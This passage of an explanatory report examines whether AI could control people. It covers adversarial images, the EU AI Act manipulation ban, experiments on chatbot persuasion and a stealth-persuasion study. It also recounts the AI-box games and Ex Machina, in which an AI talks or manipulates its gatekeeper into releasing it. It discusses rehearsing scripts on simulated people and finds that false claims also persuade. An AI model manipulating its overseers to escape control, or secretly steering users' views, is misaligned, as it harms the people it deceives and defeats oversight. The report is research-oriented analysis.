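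This comes closer to "BLIT" than anything else on record, and Peter Watts used the same principle in his novel *Blindsight* (2006), where seeing right angles gives vampires seizures. But the episode affected well under one in a thousand of its several million viewers. The flashes contained no message, so they could make a child ill but couldn't make a child buy or believe anything. In the software comparison, they could crash the system but offered no way to control it. Broadcasting rules in Britain and elsewhere provide a simple defence by limiting how fast and how brightly a programme may flash.

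### Images that fool networks and, slightly, people

The most direct evidence about cognitive exploits comes from research on computer vision. A neural network that classifies pictures gives each label a probability. An attacker can calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would alter these probabilities, then change thousands of pixels at once to make a wrong label more likely. The network then labels an elephant as a clock with high probability, while a person still sees an elephant with, at most, some faint noise.

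*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) gave an early sign that people are not completely immune to images altered to fool computer vision. When participants saw a picture very briefly and had to choose between two wrong labels, the alterations made them more likely to choose the label the attack was designed to produce. The bias was significant when they answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

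Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit. In three experiments with almost 400 people each, participants saw two versions of the same photograph and picked the one that looked more like a named object, such as a cat. In one experiment, the photograph showed something else, such as an omelette. The researchers had altered one version to look more like the named object to a neural network, and the other to look more like a different object. Averaged over all strengths of alteration, people picked the version altered to resemble the named object about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

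At the weakest setting, no colour value changed by more than 2 levels out of 255. People's choices matched the alteration in 52% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The choices of a neural network that the researchers had not used to design the images matched it in 85.3%. When the researchers asked what an altered picture showed, people made few mistakes even at the strongest setting. Veerabadran and colleagues still worry that weak effects could matter if software applied them to millions of images. They also point out that making a politician look slightly more cat-like is not the same as making him look trustworthy, which nobody had tested.

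Not everyone accepts that people and networks share this weakness. The experiments in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* used several types of images designed to fool networks, and agreement between people and machines fell almost to chance once the researchers controlled for the choice of images and the answers offered. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) adds that no known visual illusion is an adversarial example in the strict sense. Illusions depend on particular arrangements of shapes, whereas an attacker can alter almost any picture to fool a network.

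### Why one signal for everybody is unlikely

A universal exploit would have to work on brains that genes and experience have wired differently, and on people whose state changes even within a day. Software is more uniform, since an input that breaks one copy of a program breaks every identical copy. The effects above vary a great deal between people. Flicker harms a small minority, and the hidden tea advertisement worked best on those who were thirsty.

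Finding the exploit would also take an enormous number of trials. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used an evolutionary search to make images on which two vision networks disagree. Each search tried 22 images per round for up to 500 rounds, or up to 11,000 images in total. The human participants judged about 200 images in 20 minutes. At that pace, one person would need about 18 hours for a full-length search. The researchers planned 2,688 searches, which would take one person more than five years of continuous judging. People would also get bored and remember earlier images, whereas a researcher can reset a network after every trial.

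A large online platform can get round this by spreading the trials over millions of users. Advertisers and social media companies have done something like it for years, and they have a strong incentive to find a signal that people can't resist. They have found thumbnails that people click on and videos they watch for too long. This is evidence against an exploit hidden among ordinary pictures and sounds, but weaker evidence against one unlike anything people would think to show.

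Even a strong effect on perception would not be enough to produce obedience. A person who mistakes a dog for a cat can still decide whether to feed it. To make someone obey, a signal has to specify an action and override the person's reasons against it. None of the experiments was designed to do this.

The best reply is that an AI could build a model of a person, run millions of trials on it, and show people only the signals that worked best. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) supports this. The study compared ordinary networks with networks trained to resist images altered to fool them, which tend to process images more as humans do. It used each type to alter photographs towards a chosen animal, then showed people the results for a fifth of a second and offered nine possible answers. With the resistant networks, people named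 the chosen animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The ordinary networks had no such effect. The study used no human responses to design the images, so a better model alone made the difference. Later work has used such networks to steer activity in monkeys' visual cortex.

These alterations were much larger than those in the experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues. The largest, if spread evenly over the picture, would shift every colour value by about 20 levels out of 255. The alterations also added recognisable features of the new animal, so someone who reports a cat may do so partly because the picture now contains a faint one.

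Pushing hard on a model to find images that influence people tends to turn up the model's own quirks, which have no effect on a person. Reznik and colleagues showed this problem in a 2026 experiment. They took four networks that resist attacks, made 1,008 images on which pairs of them confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The networks matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of other participants matched them at least 85% of the time. The networks' average had to be close to 50%, because whenever one network in a pair matched a person's choice, the other did not. But no network did clearly better than the rest, and each was confidently wrong about roughly half of its images. On the same images, 17 networks not used to make them agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

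Better models will shrink this gap, so stronger effects on what people see at a glance are plausible. Controlling what people do would also require a model of motives and decisions. An AI that used such a model to search ordinary sentences for the most convincing ones would be attempting superhuman persuasion, which doesn't depend on bypassing judgement.

### The ban in European law

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques, in Article 5(1)(a), covers "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" and purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The European Commission's first proposal covered only subliminal techniques. The European Parliament pushed to add the other two, along with unintended effects, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains.

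Under the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban applies only when several conditions hold at once. Besides meeting the threshold of significant harm, the technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. The ban covers both whoever puts such a system on the market and whoever uses it.

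The guidelines' examples of subliminal techniques include images flashed too briefly to notice, quiet or masked speech, and pictures hidden inside other pictures. Another is a stimulus "entirely undetectable by the human senses" under normal conditions, which is puzzling because it is not obvious how such a signal could reach the mind. The guidelines also mention "dream-hacking" and a game whose headset reads brain activity and trains players, without their knowledge, to reveal their bank details. A hidden signal is illegal only if it also meets the other conditions, and a signal that has no effect normally wouldn't meet them.

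Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, but minor harm such as a bruise doesn't count. To decide whether harm is significant, the authorities should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects, and how vulnerable they are. The legal scholar Denemark (2025) calls "significant harm" ambiguous in *Regulating the Unseen*. An AI version of Vicary's projector would probably be legal under this article even if it worked, because buying popcorn does little harm. It would still be illegal on television, because a separate directive bans subliminal techniques in audiovisual advertising, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*.

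The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, and the Commission published the guidelines two days later. The guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, and the EU's Court of Justice has the last word on what the article means. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the changes postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027. The manipulation ban remains in force, and two further prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, these cover systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

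The ban is better suited to the danger described in fiction than to the one researchers have measured. It would clearly cover a signal that made someone empty their bank account, but probably not an alteration that changed two choices in a hundred across millions of pictures. The number of people affected counts under the guidelines, but they also require a material and significant effect on each individual, and they exclude minor influence.

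## Machines that win people over by talking

In this scenario, a machine talks well enough to control a person's decisions through ordinary language alone, without hidden signals. The person is alert, suspicious and free to refuse, yet still complies. Anyone who finds this plausible has to explain why the person wouldn't refuse.

### The AI-box wager

Around 2000, people who worried about advanced AI often proposed keeping it "in a box", meaning a sealed computer that could only exchange text with its programmers. Yudkowsky, who later wrote the essay on fictional evidence, thought a much cleverer mind would talk the programmers into letting it out. When people replied that they could always refuse, he offered a bet. He would play the AI in a private chat, and the sceptic would play the gatekeeper. He would pay $10 if the gatekeeper hadn't released him after at least two hours.

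Yudkowsky won in March 2002 against Nathan Russell, and again that July, with $20 at stake, against David McFadzean. The second game took about four hours, according to his 2002 email *Re: AI-Box Experiments*. He then published rules for future games. The AI player may lie and may promise anything within the fiction, but may not offer real money or favours. The gatekeeper has to release the AI voluntarily, so tricking him into typing the wrong words doesn't count. The gatekeeper may use bad logic or drop out of character, provided he keeps talking. Neither player may reveal anything except the result.

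Yudkowsky's later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more games, for which people offered stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the other two and then stopped because, he wrote, "I didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose". He has disclosed only that his method involved no special trick.

The wins refute the claim that text alone could never change the mind of someone who had resolved to refuse, since a single honest case is enough to do so. They are weak evidence of how often it would work. Three wins in five games are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and the five gatekeepers weren't a random sample. By Yudkowsky's account, the last three were curious and didn't seem sincerely convinced that an AI could never persuade them.

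The stakes were also far lower than in the real decision. A gatekeeper who gave in lost only money and released no actual AI. Hal Finney, a programmer on the mailing list, asked at the time how committed the gatekeepers had been, and suggested that outsiders question them in public beforehand. Yudkowsky liked the idea. Because the conversations were kept secret, we also don't know why gatekeepers gave in. A gatekeeper might have lost the argument, or might have thought that a win for the AI would get people to take the danger seriously. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

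His rules also remove two of the most common defences against a persuader. The gatekeeper can't walk away during the agreed time or talk it over with friends. That is reasonable for testing whether words can persuade someone, but a real laboratory could require two people to approve the decision, and could make them wait overnight before they do.

### From one gatekeeper to everybody

Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014) gives the boxed AI a body. Caleb, a young programmer, spends a week interviewing a robot called Ava through a glass wall at the home of her inventor, Nathan. Ava secretly causes power cuts and uses them to warn Caleb not to trust Nathan. Caleb comes to believe that she cares for him and that Nathan will erase her mind, so he reprograms the doors to let her out. She walks out and leaves him locked inside.

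Nathan turns out to be testing whether Ava could use Caleb to escape. He had chosen a lonely man and based her face on the pornography Caleb watched. Her best argument was also true, since Nathan did intend to erase her. This makes the film more believable than a story about irresistible words, because swindlers choose their victims too. But it also makes the film poor evidence about what an AI could do by text with a guard it hadn't chosen.

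In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six "superpowers" an AI might have: social manipulation, hacking, strategy, technology research, economic productivity and improving its own intelligence. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, says an AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and get people to do what it wants. An AI that lacked this skill could build it if it were good at AI research. By Bostrom's definition, an AI has this superpower only if it is substantially better at social manipulation than the rest of civilisation put together, including every advertiser, diplomat and preacher.

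Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in October 2023 that AI would be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that many people would get "one-shotted" by very persuasive superintelligences, and added "I might be one of them". Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reproduces both posts. "One-shotted" is gaming slang for being killed with a single hit, which, taken literally, sounds more like Langford's deadly pictures than like a conversation. Musk didn't define the term or give an example (EconoTimes, *Elon Musk Says Many Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super Intelligences*, 2026).

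Neither post contains an argument. Altman and Musk may know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't, but they also sell AI, and saying that it might overpower its users makes it sound impressive.

### What "superhuman" would mean

Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, has proposed a rough scale. The four tiers appear in Linch (2026), *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world*:

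| Tier | Linch's examples |
|---|---|
| Median human | none given |
| Median professional, at their own job | salespeople making sales, diplomats negotiating |
| Peak human | Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion, Henry Kissinger or Zhou Enlai in diplomacy |
| Superhuman | meaningfully better than the peak in several important respects |

Linch uses "persuasion" broadly, so "superhuman persuasion" covers manipulation as well as honest argument. It includes lying, emotional pressure, misleading selections of true facts, and changing what people think everyone else believes. It excludes crude force and plain payment.

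In October 2026 Linch placed AI between the first and second tiers overall. A second article, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), estimates that AI falls between the professional and the peak human in the laboratory, and between the median human and the professional outside it. The difference matters because the laboratory results mostly come from single text conversations, while the wider definition includes friendships, frauds and political movements.

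For the top tier, Linch asks readers to picture an AI substantially better than Clinton at politics or Zhou at diplomacy, and explicitly does not mean a cognitive exploit or an impossibly good arguer. Everyone who talks to such an AI could still refuse, and many would. But suppose a plan needs five people to agree, each deciding independently. A persuader who succeeds half the time with each person gets all five about 3% of the time. With an 80% success rate, the figure is about 33%. That makes the plan about ten times as likely to go through, though each person would notice only a rather convincing colleague.

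The scale has no units, though. Chess ratings show when a program passes the world champion, but nobody can say how far Zhou was ahead of the next diplomat, or how many "important respects" would be enough. Linch's top tier is also far below Bostrom's superpower, since a machine could beat every individual politician and still be weaker than all of them together. People who argue over whether superhuman persuasion is possible often have different tiers in mind.

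### Why a machine might pass the human peak

The simplest argument is that a machine could combine the strengths of people who are already very persuasive. Suppose ten persuaders with different styles each win over 10% of the people they talk to. If success with one style is unrelated to success with another, about 35% of people (0.9^10) would resist all ten, and the other 65% would give in to at least one. A machine that had mastered all ten styles and always chose the right one for each person would win over more than six times as many people as any one of the persuaders, without needing a new style.

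That result assumes that the same gullible 10% don't fall for every style, and that the machine can tell which style suits whom. If either is false, combining the styles gains nothing. Trying them in turn may not work either, since a listener who has just seen through one style is unlikely to trust the next. Researchers could test both assumptions by having the same people talk to several persuaders on comparable subjects, measuring how far the successes overlap, and checking whether an AI can predict who will respond to whom.

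A machine also has more patience and knowledge than any human. It doesn't take offence or need sleep, and it can recall a relevant fact about almost anything within seconds. There is some evidence that knowledge matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat expert human persuaders, but coached debaters matched it when it had to keep its messages as short as theirs.

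A machine's endless patience is less useful than it seems, because the listener loses patience first. Tadepalli notes that volunteers in an experiment have agreed to pay attention, whereas a political canvasser has to keep people listening. Yudkowsky's two-hour rule also guaranteed him a listener. Endless patience would help most with people who already choose to come back every day.

The third argument, from a commenter on the LessWrong post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, is that an AI with an accurate simulation of someone could try many arguments on it and keep the one that worked. The AI might write several openings, simulate the person's likely replies to each, continue each simulated conversation for a few turns, and send the opening that most often led to agreement. It would repeat the process after each real reply. Chess programs choose moves in much the same way. An AI that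 couldn't simulate individuals could still work out which arguments suit which kinds of people.

A chess program works from the exact rules of the game, but a machine that rehearses scripts on a simulated person works from a guess about how the real person will respond. Suppose the scripts' real effects and the simulation's errors follow bell curves of equal width. The script that scores best will then, on average, have only half the advantage it appeared to have, because it won partly through the simulation's errors. Under the same assumptions, testing 10,000 scripts instead of 100 raises the winner's real advantage by only about half. Researchers met the same problem with images designed to fool neural networks, many of which exploited quirks that people didn't share.

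Rehearsal could therefore be useful without making anyone irresistible. To test this, researchers could have one copy of an AI choose its arguments by simulation and another choose without it, then compare how well the two persuade real people. The simulation has to predict how people respond when somebody is trying to change their minds, not just what they say in surveys.

### Why it might not

Some critics doubt that intelligence brings influence. In a talk summarised by Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026), the programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski says that even Stephen Hawking couldn't have talked a cat into a carrier. But gatekeepers, unlike cats, understand English. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a stronger objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom compares a supercomputer's relation to humans with a human's relation to a mouse, and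 Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant's relation to a mouse. An elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but doesn't control the mouse's life. This shows that intelligence doesn't automatically bring influence, but not that an AI trained on human conversation would lack it.

Another commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* objects on evolutionary grounds, suggesting that humans are much closer to the limit in persuasion than in mathematics. Persuading others has long helped people find partners and allies, whereas our ancestors never depended on proving theorems. Listeners were also under pressure to resist persuasion, since those who believed everyone would have lost food and friends. The commenter therefore expects AI to surpass humans at mathematics long before persuasion, which is roughly the opposite of Altman's forecast.

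But evolution works under constraints. Human legs evolved over a long time, and cars are still faster. A human persuader has only one brain and one lifetime, and has a reputation to lose. Human defences against persuasion also evolved in response to other humans. For example, a long, thoughtful letter used to show that the writer had made an effort for the recipient, but a machine can write one in seconds. The commenter also had doubts, because AI already writes good legal arguments and persuasive forum posts. Others replied that these are structured debates, which are very different from what the cult leader Charles Manson did to his followers.

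If the evolutionary argument is right, AI should do best at the kinds of persuasion that are new to our species, such as typed arguments about tax policy with a stranger. Its advantage should shrink in groups, in long relationships and wherever people can check a reputation. Experiments could test this by comparing these settings.

The third objection is that AI can't get enough practice at persuasion. A program learning mathematics can attempt millions of problems and have a computer check the answers. Persuasion needs a human listener, and the result that matters may not appear for months. The results are also noisy. Suppose people's opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 points, and one script shifts them one point more than another. Researchers would need about 6,300 people per script to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard.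 Measuring opinions before and after would reduce the number, but testing a script would still take far more work than checking a proof.

The cost of practice conversations won't protect people on its own, however. If each conversation cost, say, $5, a million would cost $5 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. Companies with popular chatbots already have enormous numbers of conversations, including some in which users say they have changed their minds. A chatbot that sold goods would get an automatic signal with each sale. So feedback is scarce partly because of what companies choose to train for.

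The shortage is more serious for influence that takes months or happens only once. For example, a company can't stage thousands of revolutions to learn which tactics work. Linch still considers superhuman persuasion reasonably likely in the near future, but wrote in December 2026 that it now seemed somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research.

### Have the best cult leaders reached a ceiling?

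The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist has questioned whether anything could be more persuasive than the most persuasive humans. He argued that an AI might become another L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but that it isn't clear anything could be a "super-Hubbard" who attracts even people with no taste for cults. In some activities, extra ability does stop helping beyond a certain point. For example, two competent players of noughts and crosses will always draw, however clever one of them is.

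Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied that the burden of proof lies with whoever thinks an ability stops at the highest level seen so far. Socrates might have supposed that nothing could be colder than an Athenian winter. Physicists later found a real lower limit to temperature, but they had experiments and a theory to support it. Alexander also thought Hubbard was the wrong record-holder. He pointed to Hitler, who by his account joined a party of 55 members, and to Muhammad, who began with his own family and had conquered Arabia by the time he died. (Alexander added that he wasn't calling Muhammad evil or manipulative, only a genius at creating movements.)

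Alexander is right that the best human performance isn't an upper limit. His examples are weaker evidence that persuasion could be far more effective than Hubbard's, because those leaders had much more than words. Hitler's party never won more than 37% of the vote in a free national election. He became chancellor because the president appointed him, and after that he controlled the police. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, which takes Alexander's side, acknowledges that converts are hard to win and that religions have grown mostly through births, conquest and official adoption.

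Another problem is that leaders who rose from nothing may have been lucky. If a million people try to start a movement and each has a one-in-a-million chance, on average one will succeed, and historians will credit that person with extraordinary gifts. A skilled leader should succeed repeatedly in different circumstances, but very few have risen from nothing twice. According to the post, Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before carrying them out, which suggests that they weren't merely lucky, but many people who failed also wrote down their plans.

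How much people differ in their ability to persuade is easier to study than the careers of dictators. Researchers could randomly assign listeners to a hundred persuaders and measure how much the persuaders' results differ beyond what chance would produce. Sceptics would expect small differences, because they think good salespeople succeed mainly by finding the right customers and approaching many of them. Large, stable differences would show that skill matters and that a machine could become more persuasive by copying the best persuaders.

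Even small differences between people wouldn't prove that a ceiling exists. People might be similar because they share the same limits, just as the fastest and slowest adults all run slower than a motorbike. The direct test is to try increasingly capable AI models on comparable listeners and see whether the results level off. If they do, the ceiling holds for that task and setting, though it may be higher for an adviser someone has trusted for five years.

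### What AI companies test for

OpenAI used to rate its models' powers of persuasion on a formal scale. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company tests for, was published in December 2023 and covered persuasion along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and autonomy. The top level, "critical", meant a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. That is close to the zombified society and far above Linch's top tier. OpenAI rated GPT-4o and o1 "medium", which meant they were roughly as persuasive as ordinary human writing.

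In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of abilities its framework tracks. The revised framework covers abilities that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The risk must also be plausible, measurable, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A slow shift in public opinion would probably not meet the last condition. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations. OpenAI can use these to stop a customer who misuses a model, but they don't set a level of persuasive ability at which the company must add safeguards before release.

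Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. In November, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold. The definition doesn't quantify "substantially". It also concerns people who misuse a model, so a different part of the framework covers an AI that persuades people to release it from confinement for its own purposes.

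Anthropic wrote in the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it recognised the risks of highly persuasive models but didn't think the ability was well enough understood to include in its commitments. By contrast, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to assess harmful manipulation as one of four specified risks of their most advanced models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all signed. The code covers influence on large populations, such as an electorate, and on individual decision-makers in high-stakes positions, which would include Yudkowsky's gatekeeper.

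## How much conversation with an AI changes minds

Thresholds for persuasion are useful only if researchers can measure persuasion, which they now do routinely. They usually pay people to discuss a political question with a chatbot and ask for their opinions before and after. The effects are large compared with ordinary campaigning. Outside such experiments, the effects have so far been much smaller, and most of the debate is about why.

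### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with people in the UK about 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, puts the average shift in people's views at around 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Conversations shifted views 41% to 52% more than a single written message did, depending on the model.

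Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than extra training aimed at persuasion or instructions to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. Microtargeting, which means tailoring a message to a person's traits or data to influence them more, added very little. This counts against the theory, popular since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, that whoever holds our data can steer us. A chatbot in a live conversation may not need a profile, because the other person keeps telling it what they object to. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

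Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots during election campaigns in the US, Canada and Poland, and published the results in *Nature* in 2025. Each chatbot supported one of the leading candidates. The one supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The effect was presumably smaller in the US because Americans had made up their minds about Trump long before.

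Tadepalli describes these effects as several times larger than those of typical political advertisements. But comparisons with advertisements favor the chatbot, because a conversation takes far more of a person's time. In one experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the human case for immigration was a video of 30 to 60 seconds, while a chat could last 500 seconds. A better test gives a skilled human and a chatbot a quarter of an hour each.

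### Champions and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, recording 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a partner for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The partner was either a human persuader or an AI instructed to argue from facts, and nobody told the person which. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

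The researchers sought out strong human opponents. They held an elimination tournament for 1,154 people from a survey website and invited back roughly the best tenth. For comparison, 132 people from the same site took part without being selected for skill. The researchers also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Finally, they hired 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best persuader in each skilled group won £1,000.

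| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI shifted people's views by about 13 points, roughly 50% more than the debaters did before coaching. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group.

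The experiments also give some support to sceptics who expected individual skill to matter little among human persuaders. Persuaders within a group typically differed by less than a point. The individual estimates are rough, because each person held only about 8 to 25 conversations on average. The best estimate, for a coached debater, was still 4 points below AI, so the results do not support the idea that the best humans have reached a ceiling on persuasion.

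The AI's advantage came from writing longer messages and replying faster. It wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The researchers gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. These debaters then made about 50% more factual claims, but their results improved by only 1 point, which could be chance. When the researchers then limited the AI to about the debaters' speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (the difference was 0.0 points, give or take 1.7).

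The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Across 13 groups of persuaders, both human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. The average number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so false claims apparently helped persuade people too. People whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to suspect them of making things up.

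Speed, length and the number of claims all changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the effect. Each claim might persuade people a little. A longer list might also be more likely to include the one argument that suits a particular listener, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims. Which explanation is right matters for whether the effect counts as persuasion or manipulation. People can inspect and reject a stated reason, but nobody can check 37 claims in 14 minutes, or one every 23 seconds.

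At equal speed and length, a leading AI did about as well as a coached champion, which is far from irresistible. The setting also handicapped the human persuaders in some ways, since they had to type, couldn't paste in prepared text, and were talking to strangers. A canvasser on a doorstep or a friend on the phone might do better.

### Signatures and small change

People may report a changed opinion without acting differently, so in their fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI could also change donations. They recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and measured how much of a £1 bonus people would give to that charity. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more and those who talked to AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI's effect was therefore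 over three times as large. (An earlier version of the paper put it at nearly three.) The difference of 14.7 pence is more certain than the ratio, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anything from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Linch thinks the paper overstates this result, since giving fractions of a pound may not be a good guide to real donations.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether a chatbot could persuade people to sign real petitions. Across two studies, 14,779 adults in the UK talked to a chatbot for about seven minutes, either about something neutral or about one of eight petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as signing, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. The persuasive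 conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study. In the second, it raised signing by 19.7 points, from about 21% to about 40%, which means about one person in five signed who otherwise wouldn't have.

Opinions moved much less. In the second study, support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations. This rise came mainly from people who had not supported the cause, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. The machine got these supporters to act on views they already held, which political scientists call mobilisation. People who collect signatures outside supermarkets do the same thing, and it involves no loss of will.

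The most effective tactics also differed. Instructing the AI to give many facts about the issue changed opinions the most in the second study but was the least effective way to get signatures, though it still added 16.2 points. The most effective instruction, which added 23.7 points, let the AI combine several approaches, such as helping people plan when and how they would sign, or asking for a small commitment before a larger one.

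The researchers found no correlation between a method's effect on opinions and its effect on signing, and they warn that studies of opinion alone may mislead. The warning is fair, but the evidence for it is thin. The first study found a correlation of 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.5. In the second study, all eight tactics were almost equally effective at getting signatures, so there was too little variation to reveal much of a correlation.

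The effect also seems to shrink as the task gets more tedious. The first study let people raise more money for the cause by clicking on a screen up to 100 times. Those who had talked to the persuasive chatbot clicked an average of 2.3 more times than the others, and this small difference was no longer significant when the researchers left out the petition on child poverty.

### How quickly it wears off

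In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the people who had talked to AI and the human experts. 2,782 of them rated the same policies again, 5 to 10 months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People in the charity experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

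Studies with shorter follow-ups have found that more of the effect remains. In the *Science* study of 19 models, roughly two fifths of it remained after a month. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found in 2024 that talking to GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later. Perhaps people retain a specific rebuttal of a specific claim more easily than a general leaning.

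A campaign could limit the effect of this decay by holding its conversations in the week before the vote. To gain lasting control, a machine would have to keep repeating the conversations, and nobody has tested what that does. Suppose each monthly conversation added 13 points, and 60% of the accumulated effect faded before the next one. The total would eventually level off at about 22 points just after each conversation (13 ÷ 0.6) and fall to about 9 before the next. That would be a considerable influence, but it would stop growing, and it would fade if the conversations ended. This calculation assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first. Later conversations may work less well if people get bored of the argument, or better if they come to trust the machine more.

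### An assistant with a hidden brief

In all of these experiments, the AI openly argued for a position. More sinisterly, an AI could slip arguments into ordinary conversations without saying that it means to persuade. In May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or sinus treatments. This was too clumsy to go unnoticed, but a company could try to be subtler.

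*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how well a chatbot could secretly change its users' political views. The researchers built a chatbot that could search the web, generate images and talk aloud, and users could import their preferences from other assistants. Registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks. The first group carried on as before. The second did too, but had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. The third received a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everybody.

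The chatbot had secret instructions to include one or two sentences for or against basic income, at most once per conversation and only when the conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes or automation. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm opinions about it and partly because it fits into many everyday conversations.

Eight weeks of the stealth campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction. The single overt conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If one of the proposals, a payment of $1,500 a month for every adult, had been on a ballot, the overt conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the stealth campaign by 1. The stealth campaign's effect on the vote could easily be zero, since the plausible range runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

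These results are consistent with the earlier experiments, because the overt conversation produced the usual large effect in the same group of people. The same two models had also shifted opinions on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in a separate overt test. The stealth campaign failed for other reasons, and the numbers allow a rough estimate of how much each one mattered.

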